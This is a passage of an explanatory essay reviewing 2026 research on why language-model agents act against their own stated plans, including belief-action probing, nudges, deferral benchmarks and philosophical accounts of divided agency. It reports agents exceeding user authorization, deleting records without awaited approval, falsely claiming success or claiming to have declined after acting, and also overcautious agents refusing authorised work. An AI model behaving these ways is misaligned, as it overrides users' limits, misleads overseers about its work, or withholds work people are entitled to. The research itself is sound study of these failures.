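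The customer service results are harder to explain away. Li and colleagues changed one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. Four of the strongest fast systems answered every question about the changed records correctly, but they changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases.

### Splitting regret in two

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap inside gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a nine-by-nine grid, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step it saw the whole grid, reasoned in words and moved left, right, up or down. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions.

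The researchers used probes to estimate what the model "believed" about its position, the key and the door. A probe is a small program that learns to predict a fact from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes one of the simplest kinds. Researchers average the activations recorded before the model answers "yes", do the same for "no", and check which average is closer to the activations for a new question. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it.

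The researchers also needed to know what the model "wanted", and inferred this from its moves by inverse reinforcement learning. This method assigns a value g to every situation so as to make the observed moves as probable as possible, on the assumption that

probability of a move ∝ e^g(situation after the move).

With beliefs and values in hand, Okcu and colleagues calculated the regret of each move, which is how much value the agent can expect to lose compared with the best move for wherever it really is. They split it into two parts:

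- Belief-action gap, R = expected value of the best single move, given the beliefs − expected value of the move taken.
- Value of information, I = expected value if the agent could learn its true situation before moving − expected value of the best single move, given the beliefs.

The total regret is R + I, where R is the expected value an agent loses by not taking the best action given its beliefs, and I is the expected value it loses because it is uncertain. Only R counts against the agent's choice. In a worked example, an agent unsure of its position moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Moving up would have been worth 3.95 on the same beliefs, so R is 1.48. An agent that knew exactly where it was could expect 5.34, so I is 1.39.

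The researchers compared the model's moves after reasoning with moves they forced it to make before reasoning. The average belief-action gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The value of information rose from 0.214 to 0.314 because the decoded beliefs became less precise; the probe identified the exact cell in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and 13.1% after. By this measure, the model's moves fit its beliefs better after reasoning, although its beliefs about the grid were no more precise. However, the probe reads only three tokens at each point, and the model can still look back at the grid.

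The inferred values are weaker evidence than the probes. They predict only 29.2% of the moves made before reasoning, while guessing among four directions would get 25%. Values that fit the moves so badly will produce a large gap whatever the model's preferences are. After reasoning, the values predict 45.2% of moves, so some of the gap's fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may just reflect this better fit. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not identify the cause of any particular failure.

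A control experiment on grids with four rooms avoids part of this problem. The researchers fitted values to the same activations twice, once to predict the model's own moves and once to predict the best moves. Accuracy was 45.4% for the model's moves and 96.0% for the best ones. The activations contained much better information about what to do than the model's behaviour showed, although good moves are also easier to predict because they follow a more regular pattern than a model's mistakes. In three further cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported that direction as blocked when asked separately.

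### The forced first move as a measure of impulse

The move the researchers forced the model to make before reasoning is a usable measure of impulse. It shows which action training makes most likely without deliberation. Because the model and the grid stay the same, a different move after reasoning must come from either the reasoning or random sampling, and repeated runs can distinguish the two.

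This reading calls for caution because much of the "impulse" may be a bias towards one word, whatever the grid looks like. Before reasoning, the model gave RIGHT a probability of 0.66 in cases where it eventually went right, but gave UP and DOWN only 0.14 when it eventually went up or down. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* deals with a similar problem by randomly assigning the letters A and B to the answers, so that probe results don't reflect a bias towards a letter instead of a decision. Shuffling the names of the directions would control for the word bias here.

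OpenAI also trained gpt-oss-20b to reason before it answers. The model rarely had to answer at once in training, so the move it makes when told to do so may be closer to noise than to habit. Its trained response to a grid may be to start reasoning. The measure would better suit an agent like the one cleaning up customer records if researchers forced the choice when the agent normally acts without much thought, such as right after a tool returns results.

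### Whether the written reasoning decides the action

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model up to 80 times during a decision and made it name a move immediately. Its answer changed six times on average before settling. In the median decision, the answer settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the model later stated a choice in its reasoning, the forced answers had nearly always settled earlier, typically by about 500 tokens.

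About half the reasoning therefore came after the model's preference had stopped changing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other reasoning models. Reasoning before the boundary appears to influence the answer, while later steps seem to have no causal effect on it. But the point where a preference settles can only be identified afterward. Even when gpt-oss-20b gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance that its preference would still change, so the second half of the reasoning may have served as a check that usually found no reason to switch.

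Correcting factual mistakes does not explain most of the changes in the model's preferred move. The researchers asked the model about the walls, the key and the door as it reasoned. Its preferred move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with a change in whether one of its answers was correct. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from a good move to a bad one, all of its answers stayed correct.

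To test whether the written reasoning affects the choice of move, the researchers paired the grid from one decision with reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move originally chosen for the grid 0.13 to 0.17. Adding a single sentence with the claim that the grid had been rechecked and the runner-up was correct switched the preferred move in every case where the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was above 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the move less than 10% of the time.

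Editing the activations directly did much less. The researchers edited them at the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where they could predict well how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, as often as adding a random direction. Replacing the whole internal state there with one from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. Being able to read a decision from activations therefore doesn't guarantee that editing them will change it, although other edits might succeed.

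Editing a model's activations did change its choices in *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether two small open models would call a tool. A probe could predict the choice before the model had generated any reasoning, scoring above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the strongest setting, pushing the activations towards or away from a tool call flipped between 11% and 79% of choices.

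The reasoning often adapted to the flip. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool controlled the volume. The unedited model explained that it couldn't play music. The edited model noticed the same mismatch, explained it away and set the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues kept applying the push while the model reasoned, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of a choice made beforehand or establish that the model decides first and reasons afterwards. Early prediction may also just mean that the question was easy, since the list of tools often makes the answer obvious. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene, a probe at a point in the prompt before reasoning scored only 0.66, compared with 0.63 for a prediction from the text alone. After reasoning, the probe scored 0.98, so in that case the decision seems to have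 formed during reasoning. When the model answered without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 at the same point in the prompt.

Question difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, settled on answers to simple recall questions long before their text revealed those answers. Stopping the models once a probe predicted the answer with high confidence saved up to 80% of the tokens on those questions, with little loss of accuracy. It saved up to 30% on difficult science questions, which is consistent with the models needing more of their reasoning there.

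### Nudges

Small features of a situation can also pull an agent away from its aim. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight models play a game that other researchers had already run with people. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes and tries to finish with as many points as possible. The player knows the value of each prize but must give up points to see how many of each a basket contains.

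When the game offered one basket as the default, people took it 88% of the time, compared with 51% when it was unmarked. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose the unmarked basket about as often as people did, but took it almost every time when it was the default. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the default around 90% of the time, close to the rate for people. Taking the default was reasonable, since it was the basket with the most prizes overall, and the models that accepted it earned at least as much as people did.

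Suggestions are better evidence that a cue can outweigh an agent's aim. In some rounds, the game recommended a random basket at the start and revealed its largest number of prizes for free. People took the recommendation 37% of the time, while the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time. People earned about the same with recommendations as without them, but GPT-4o's average fell from 171 points to below 160.

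In other rounds, the suggestion came after the player had picked a basket, which is closer to a test of commitment. Most models accepted it more often than people did, sometimes swapping a better basket for a worse one. But Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini accepted it less than half as often as people did.

Cherep and colleagues suspect sycophancy, a tendency to please the user that models pick up from human feedback, but they did not test this. If a model takes the suggestion as the user's wish, then following it is a response to conflicting instructions rather than a lapse. Telling the models that the suggestion came from a random number generator would help to test this. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove their sensitivity to nudges. In the later published version, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026), the sensitivity of some newer reasoning models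 fell to human levels, but inconsistently and with much more computation.

### Telling the explanations apart

One explanation is that models imitate text that is common in their training data or context. Schmied and colleagues' made-up histories test this well because they vary how often a button appears without increasing its reward. Imitation explained most of the smallest model's choices but few of the largest model's. Imitation may matter more over long tasks, where agents drift towards their own earlier behaviour and fall back on workflows from training. A researcher could test this on the agent cleaning up customer records by varying the number of earlier deletions in its log, with approval missing every time. If the agent skips approval more often after a long run of deletions, imitation is at least part of the cause.

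Another possibility is that training rewards agents for finishing quickly, but none of these experiments isolates that effect. Reinforcement learning made the bandit agents explore *more*, because they earned rewards over the whole game, so reward training does not always make agents hasty, though it may fail to make them patient. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that on hard problems, reinforcement learning led models to become confident too early, even though this should not earn them more reward. The models rarely produced reasoning in which confidence built up gradually, so training had little of it to reinforce. Larger models were more prone to early confidence even before reinforcement learning, so reward cannot be the only cause. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, penalise one for each extra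 step, and compare how often they skip an approval.

The idea that models reason only to justify a choice they have already made fits easy questions and the later part of long reasoning, but not the transplant experiment, in which replacing the reasoning changed the moves. To test whether the idea fits a particular agent, one could replace its reasoning just before it deletes records with a sound argument for waiting. If the agent still deletes them, the reasoning did not determine its action.

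The remaining explanation is that the link between information and action is weak, and fast models provide strong evidence for this. Li and colleagues wrote situations with four rules in order of priority and told each model to apply the first rule whose condition held. The model had to find the relevant facts in a log of events. JEV, a commercial system from TypeSafe AI, answered questions about those facts almost perfectly, and always chose correctly when given only the facts. When given the log instead, it chose correctly 79% of the time. Adding JEV's own answers to the log raised this to 97%, although the answers contained only facts that JEV could already find.

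About half of JEV's errors came from applying a lower-priority rule whose condition was also true. Most of the others were responses to true but irrelevant facts. Such facts did even more harm to Cloudflare's model Clef, whose accuracy rose by 33 percentage points to 92% when the researchers removed them. Their effect looks much like that of a nudge.

When choosing actions in a household game, JEV often lacked the next sub-goal, such as fetching a mug before washing it. Giving it the relevant facts raised its accuracy by 5 points, and giving it the right sub-goal raised it by 16. Yet in 37% of its errors, JEV had named both the facts and the sub-goal correctly when asked separately. Of these experiments, this comes closest to showing an agent that can state the right plan but doesn't follow it. However, those answers were not in JEV's context when it chose. Its accuracy improved when researchers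 put the sub-goal there, which suggests that a plan needs to be in context when the agent chooses.

GPT-6.1 gained almost nothing from either kind of help. In the test with four rules, it chose correctly 93% of the time from the log and every time when it was given only the facts. In 60 of its 86 errors it had got at least one relevant fact wrong, and adding its own answers to the log only repeated those mistakes. Once it could reason before choosing, most of its remaining errors on this test came from getting the facts wrong.

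## Waiting, asking and doing nothing as choices

Deferral means holding back an action on purpose until a condition is met, such as a manager's approval or the arrival of missing information. The agent that cleans up customer records defers when it emails its list of duplicates to the manager and leaves the records alone until the reply comes. The deletion stays in its plan. Other ways of not deleting anything can look the same from outside:

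- Refusal: the agent declines the action and has no plan to take it later, for example because the user wants to hide the records from an auditor.
- Abstention: the agent does nothing because nothing it could do would be right, for example because there are no duplicates.
- Asking: the agent seeks information or permission. It can ask without deferring, as the Antigravity agent did, and it can defer without asking, for example until a nightly backup finishes.
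- Stopping when done: the agent has completed the plan and ends its run.

Researchers often use "abstention" for the first three together.

### Why holding back is hard to learn

A language model has to output something every time the harness calls it, so even waiting takes an output, such as a message without a tool call or a command that pauses the program. In other kinds of AI, researchers can make waiting an ordinary move. *Let it Cook* (2026) gives reinforcement learning agents a "wait" action, such as standing still while coffee brews. In some environments, the trained agents waited for over half the task without performing any worse.

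Language model agents may get little practice at waiting, asking or doing nothing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, use the term "compliance bias" for the incentive to proceed when it isn't justified, and trace it to three sources. In training, human raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task. Benchmarks mostly score finished tasks. Companies track completion rates and the number of turns, and both look worse when an agent asks questions.

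A benchmark rewards guessing over asking if it counts only completed tasks and has no simulated user to reply. If a request leaves out a customer's ID and the agent can guess it correctly 30% of the time, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while asking earns nothing. A wrong guess scores no worse than a question. Benchmarks can also reward doing nothing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an agent that returned only empty responses and still scored 38% on a customer service benchmark, more than GPT-4o.

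Their remedy is "informed abstention", a pause that blocks the next tool call, names what is missing and starts a specific way of getting it. They distinguish three kinds of gap:

| Gap | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The user asks for a bonus for Sarah, without saying which Sarah or how much | Ask for those details only |
| Verification | A tool's reply doesn't show whether the last change worked | Make one limited check, then continue or hand over to a person |
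| Authority | The next step would delete data, and nobody has approved that deletion | State exactly what it will do and wait for approval |

Waiting, asking and doing nothing are all deferrals in the sense used here, because the agent keeps the task and postpones only the next step. The pause also leaves a record, so an operator can tell it from a crash.

### Fixing a bug that does not exist

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can leave working code alone. The researchers took 200 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, applied the correct fix to each, and then gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was to leave the code as it was, though agents could add tests or comments without penalty. Five models in four harnesses made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The researchers call this action bias, a tendency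 to act when it would be right to wait, ask or do nothing.

The wording of the request had a large effect. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or, if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

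More reasoning had little effect. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of correct abstention rose from 61.5% at the lowest of four reasoning effort levels to 65.8% at the highest, each with a margin of error of about seven points. The 60.5% in the table comes from another run at the highest level, so two runs at the same setting differed by more than the apparent gain.

The researchers also had a language model classify what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. In about a quarter of the runs where the agent had only the bug report and made needless edits, it acknowledged that the bug was already fixed. In the rest, it seems not to have noticed. In these runs, it less often checked the project's history or tried to reproduce the bug before editing.

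The last instruction worked even though it barely changed how often Sonnet noticed that the bug was gone. Sonnet recognised this in 79.5% of runs when told to reproduce and fix the bug, and in 81.0% when also told that it could leave the code unchanged. But the share of runs in which it left the code alone rose from 65.5% to 80.5%. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on whether the agent treats doing nothing as success. They think the bias towards making changes probably comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require one.

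The agents had no plan to leave the code alone, so these needless edits are not overrides. In some cases the agent was arguably just obeying an instruction to edit the code.

Another experiment suggests that "action bias" doesn't fully describe the problem. The researchers applied a wrong fix to each of 150 bugs, so the code still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. Those figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6% with the instruction that had worked best before. An agent generally biased toward action would have edited this code. These agents seem to judge poorly whether code works and to rely instead on cues such as the wording of the request or signs that someone has already attempted a fix.

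### Counting both kinds of mistake

A test that penalises only needless action gives full marks to an agent that never does anything. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, avoid this with 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair are the same except for one change, which makes acting right in one and wrong in the other. The changes fall into eight scenarios, and the agent cleaning up customer records could meet all of them:

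| Scenario | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Missing information | The user doesn't say which database to clean |
| Ambiguous action | "Clear out" could mean archive or delete |
| Conflicting constraints | The agent must remove duplicates and keep every record |
| High stakes | Nobody can undo the deletion |
| Insufficient tools | The agent has no way to contact the manager |
| Tool failure | The email to the manager fails to send |
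| Conflicting evidence | Two logs disagree about which record is current |
| Emerging risk | A duplicate turns out to be linked to an unpaid invoice |

An agent can spot the first five from the request or the list of tools, but discovers the last three only by starting work.

The main score is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts scores 0, and so does one that always refuses. An agent that ignores the details and acts at random with probability p gets both right with probability

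p × (1 − p),

which is never more than 1/4. To do better, it has to tell the two tasks apart.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and held back correctly in 65.4% of the others. Opus acted correctly less often (76.5%) but held back correctly more often (79.0%). Across all models, the averages were 80.6% for acting and 59.1% for holding back. Models that were good at the tasks did not reliably recognise when to hold back.

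When agents should have held back, they failed in three ways. In 19.7% of runs they went ahead without objection. In 17.8% they took no wrong action but didn't tell the user there was a problem. In 2.6% they acted and then said they had declined to act, a failure called post-hoc abstention. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

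In scenarios where agents could discover the problem only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the warning sign. The information was in the context, as it was in many of the knowing-doing failures described earlier. Agents refused or asked about as often when the task would change something (63.0% of cases) as when it was only to report information (62.0%).

The scoring is strict in places. In one task, the agent has to check that a document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it, but an official registry lists the approved version as 2025. An agent that writes the briefing with a clear warning about the mismatch fails, although many users would be happy with that. Agents scored lowest when evidence conflicted, averaging 28%, which may be partly because people disagree about what a good assistant should do.

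### Questions that only time can answer

Asking or searching doesn't help when nobody can know the answer yet, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, put 40 such questions to 12 models. Each model could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Models gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two past prices, and 54.0% when they saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators. In a related experiment, a panel of invented numbers had about the same effect as a real one. The effect was far from universal, since some models never gave a probability and others nearly always did.

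Aggarwal counts any probability as a commitment, even 50%. Counting only answers at least 15 points away from 50% lowers the figure from 54.0% to 7.5%. So most of these models gave a hedged answer, rather than a bold prediction, where they should have declined. The answers were still slightly less accurate than saying 50% every time.

Asking the models to judge first whether the question was knowable cut the rate from 54.0% to 10.2%. Urging them to be thorough, in a paragraph of the same length, cut it only to 47.6%. When shown the full panel, the models judged the question unknowable 90% of the time, and after writing that down, they almost never answered. They could already make the right judgment, but it affected their choice mainly when the prompt made them state it first.

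Aggarwal then trained this restraint into a small, three-billion-parameter model, using 540 synthetic examples, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Each example included reasoning before the decision. The trained model gave no probability on any of the 40 share-price questions but still answered the matching questions that the panel could settle. With only 40 questions, the true rate at which it would give a probability on such share-price questions could be as high as about 9%.

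A rigid answer format undid much of this. When the prompt asked only for a decision and a probability, the model wrote no reasoning in any of 288 responses, though its restraint had depended on working out whether the question was answerable just before choosing. Across 11 trained versions, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%. On unknowable questions, most versions still avoided giving a probability, but they often searched the web needlessly instead of declining. One version, trained on 516 examples, gave a probability for all 48 unknowable questions about cryptocurrency and the weather. The prompts also came with different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change. But a developer whose harness accepts only a bare tool call should check that the agent still shows restraint in that format.

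### How long to wait and when to stop

An agent that defers also has to decide when to look again. She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, simulated three operations on a computer cluster that took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. The agent could pause for a time of its choice and then check whether the operation had finished. Lower scores are better:

score = number of checks × e^((time confirmed − time finished) / time finished)

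Suppose an operation finishes after 40 seconds. An agent that checks every 10 seconds confirms this immediately but needs four checks, so it scores 4. An agent that checks once, after 50 seconds, scores e^0.25, or about 1.28.

Each agent played 12 rounds and saw a summary of the previous round. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long pauses and shortened them, while GPT-5.1 estimated the wait well from the start. Qwen3-next always paused for 60 seconds, which scored well only because a minute happened to be long enough for the slowest operation. The prompt told the agents to start with a cautious delay and reduce it, so the improvement is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. People are much less predictable than computer clusters, so an agent waiting for a manager has to plan for the possibility of getting no reply.

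Recognising that a task is finished is a separate skill from finishing it. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in simulated homes, where the agent saw only camera images and had to end each task with a correct report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B achieved the right result almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. But Doubao both finished the task and reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes, and InternVL in only 17.4%. InternVL often finished the task and then wandered around until it ran out of steps. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, had the opposite problem, making a false report in 69.9% of episodes. Most models made the majority of their false claims of success when they had made no progress.

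Coding agents also keep working after they could stop. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) asked an agent whether it wanted to submit its patch as soon as the patch passed one of the agent's own tests. The agent chose to submit in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. When it continued, the patch was already correct 61% to 72% of the time. But the agent couldn't know that, and the other patches were still wrong, so some further checking was reasonable. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes that when an agent asks to stop, a separate program should decide by checking the agent's evidence that the task is complete.

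### Acting beyond permission

Deferral matters most when the agent lacks permission. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina measured how often agents exceed their permission. They collected 44 real cases, some much like what happened with Summer Yue's inbox, and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task has a "contract" that lists the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions that would exceed it. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but not to post there from the user's account.

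The sandbox leaves the forbidden action technically possible but always provides a legitimate way to finish. A simulated user answers questions but never volunteers where the limits are. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered four models in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. It was again almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%).

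Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They still exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after adjusting for model, harness, effort and type of task. But this is only a correlation, and agents may ask more readily in tasks where the limits are easier to see.

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with a tempting unauthorised shortcut and a permitted route. Agents' failures to stay within their limits seem avoidable, since for 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without breaking them. However, the tasks are short, and the score covers only the forbidden actions listed in each task's contract, so agents may also have overstepped in ways it missed.

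### When asking pays

Telling an agent to be careful can make it ask about everything, which makes it useless. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 120 simulated scenarios in which something was missing and 24 in which the user had already supplied everything, including explicit approval. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of unsafe actions the agent held back, and the second is the share of authorised actions it completed.

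| Model | No policy | Cautious instructions | Check outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

With cautious instructions, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 authorised actions, because no approval seemed to be enough. Claude Opus 4.6 held back too often even without those instructions, which is hard to describe as a bias towards compliance. The check in the last column is a program that inspects each tool call before it runs. Its results probably overstate how well it works, because it looks for the same three gaps the researchers built into the scenarios.

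A small calculation shows when a question is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that acting now would be a mistake, L the cost of that mistake, c the cost of asking (including the delay), and q the probability that asking would catch the mistake. Then

expected cost of acting = p × L

expected cost of asking first = c + (1 − q) × p × L

Asking is cheaper when q × p × L > c.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the list of duplicates contains real customers, and restoring them would take 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes. Answering a question would take the manager 10 minutes, and the manager would catch the mistake 90% of the time. Deleting at once would lead to an average of 60 minutes of restoration work. Asking first would take an average of 16 minutes, 10 for the question and 6 for restoring customers when the manager misses the mistake. Now suppose the agent wants to rename a temporary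 file, with the same 5% chance of a mistake, but one that would take only two minutes to fix. Repairs would take an average of 0.1 minutes, so the agent should rename the file without asking a 10-minute question.

Over a job with two risky deletions and 98 trivial steps, the totals are:

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never ask | 130 minutes |
| Ask before every step | 1,013 minutes |
| Ask before the two deletions only | 42 minutes |

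The objection therefore holds for an agent that always asks, which does far worse here than one that never asks, but not for an agent that asks selectively. Constant questions can also make the important ones worthless. If the manager gets used to approving everything and catches only one mistake in ten, asking before a risky deletion loses an average of 64 minutes, more than deleting without asking.

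Waiting can also do harm. If the duplicates are making customers pay twice, every hour of delay increases c, and the agent may do better to fix the most urgent records or find someone else who can approve the deletion.

The formula requires a reasonable estimate of p, and the experiments above give little reason to trust the agent's own. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a separate controller for this purpose. From a saved point in a task, the researchers try each available option, such as acting, gathering evidence, asking or handing over to a person, and record what happens. The controller learns to predict each option's chance of success, the burden of the interaction and the risk of a critical error, then picks the option with the best combination of the three.

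The calculation applies only to decisions the agent has authority to make. If the manager has reserved the deletion for herself, a low p doesn't entitle the agent to go ahead, because the manager also decides which risks to take with the records.

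## Conflict between parts of one agent

When an agent writes that it will wait for approval and then deletes the records, we might naturally say that part of it wanted to wait and another part wanted to delete, as people have long said of their own lapses. In the models below, the part that prevails controls the next action. The opposing parts exist at the same moment, unlike the successive selves in the psychiatrist George Ainslie's work.

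### Plato's argument for a divided soul

In Book 4 of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers thirsty people who refuse to drink, perhaps because the drink would harm them. From such cases he argues that the soul has parts:

1. Nothing can act, or be affected, in two opposite ways at once, if both concern the same object and the same aspect of the thing.
2. Wanting a drink and refusing it are opposites.
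3. Some people want a drink and refuse it at the same time.
4. So whatever wants the drink in these people is different from whatever refuses it.

Socrates defends the first premise against apparent counterexamples. A spinning top seems to move and stand still at once, but its rim moves while its axis stays in place. He finds a similar division in a thirsty person whose appetite wants a drink and whose reason refuses it. He adds a third part, spirit, to explain a man who is angry with himself for wanting to look at corpses. As Brown points out in *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic*, Socrates holds that the soul is both many things and one. He does not conclude that a person is really several people.

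The second premise is the weakest. Someone can want to go to two parties on the same evening, even if they can't go to both. If the thirsty person's conflict is also only between the *objects* of two desires, a single undivided thing could have both desires. Plato's argument needs wanting and refusing to be opposed in themselves, more like pulling and pushing.

The argument gives little reason to divide a language model into parts. Just before an agent acts, its model might assign a 60% probability to a delete command and 40% to ending the message. The agent can't do both, but one calculation can produce both numbers without contradiction. The agent also doesn't do opposite things at the same time. The Antigravity agent wrote "Awaiting User Confirmation" first and produced the edit afterward.

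Dividing the soul also creates a problem, because the parts can become small agents. Appetite must do more than create an urge if it is to explain how a thirsty person finds a drink. Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, argues that even the appetitive part can reason about means and ends. But a part that can do this could have conflicts of its own, such as wanting both to spend the person's last coins on wine and to keep them for supper. By Plato's principle, it would then need parts too, and those parts might need parts as well.

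The regress stops if the parts are eventually too simple to be in conflict. A hidden subagent that wants to delete records and plans how to do it would be a poor explanation of an override in an AI agent, because the subagent would be as puzzling as the agent itself. A learned tendency to call the delete tool after a list of duplicates is a better candidate, because it requires no wants or plans.

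### Davidson's partitioned mind

Davidson's three principles left open how one mind could judge an action best and do something else. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), he suggests "two semi-autonomous departments of the mind" (quoted in Haas, 2018, *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will*). One finds a course of action best, all things considered, and the other prompts a different course. Each has its own supporting network of beliefs, expectations and desires.

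Davidson's argument depends on the difference between a cause and a reason. If you grow a beautiful flower to lure a neighbour into your garden, and the neighbour comes in to look at it, your wish caused the visit but was not the neighbour's reason for it. This is ordinary between two people, but when one mental state causes another in the same person without being a reason for it, Davidson thinks we have to draw a boundary between the two states.

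That is close to the definition of an override, in which a trained response causes an agent to depart from its plan without providing a good reason to do so. But Davidson draws his boundary wherever this kind of irrationality occurs, so we can't use it to predict an override. For that, we would need a way to identify the parts before they conflict.

### Haas's three control systems

The philosopher Julia Haas instead identifies the parts using reinforcement learning and neuroscience. In *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, a Brains Blog discussion among six philosophers and psychologists, Haas defines reward as the intrinsic desirability of a stimulus and value as the total future reward an agent can expect from a state. Haas argues that the evidence points to at least three systems that guide choice by different methods.

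The Pavlovian system produces automatic responses, chiefly approaching good things and withdrawing from bad ones. It can learn which states predict reward, but its responses don't depend on whether they help to get that reward. Haas's dissertation, *Weakness of Will* (2014), cites experiments in which pigeons kept pecking at a switch even though every peck deprived them of food, and chickens could not stop approaching a food dispenser even though approaching it made them lose the food.

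The habitual system stores a value for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every experience. In the simplest case, where the outcome follows at once, the rule is

new value = old value + α × (outcome − old value),

where α sets how fast the system learns. Suppose a diner's favourite stew has a stored value of 10, another dish has a value of 6, and α is 0.2. The restaurant changes its cook, and the stew is now worth only 2. After one bad meal the stored value falls to 8.4, then to 7.1 and 6.1. Only after the fourth bad meal, at 5.3, does habit favour the other dish.

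The deliberative system works out the consequences of each action from a model of the world. Haas gives the calculation as

Q(s, a) = R(s) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′).

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, R(s) is the reward in that state, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to a new state s′. The last term is the value of the best action available in s′, and the sum covers every possible new state. A diner who hears about the new cook can use this system to switch dishes before tasting anything. But the number of branches grows quickly, so in a complicated situation the calculation is slow and prone to error.

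Haas's explanation of weakness of will depends on how the brain chooses between the systems. Each system partly evaluates the options and estimates how accurate its own prediction is likely to be. The brain gives control to the system with the highest expected accuracy, even if another system predicts more value from a different action.

Davidson's man in bed, who judges it better to stay there but gets up to brush his teeth, shows how this could happen. Suppose his deliberative system values staying in bed at 5 and brushing at 3, while his habitual system values brushing at 4 and staying in bed at 1. If the deliberative system's estimated accuracy is 70% and the habitual system's is 90%, the habitual system takes control and he gets up. His judgment comes from the deliberative system, so he can hold it sincerely and still act against it.

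A reflex can also override deliberation. In another of Haas's examples, a woman intends to help a child in distress at a park, but a frightening snake lies in her path. Her deliberative system might assign a value of 10 to reaching the child and 2 to staying back, but her Pavlovian system still makes her recoil.

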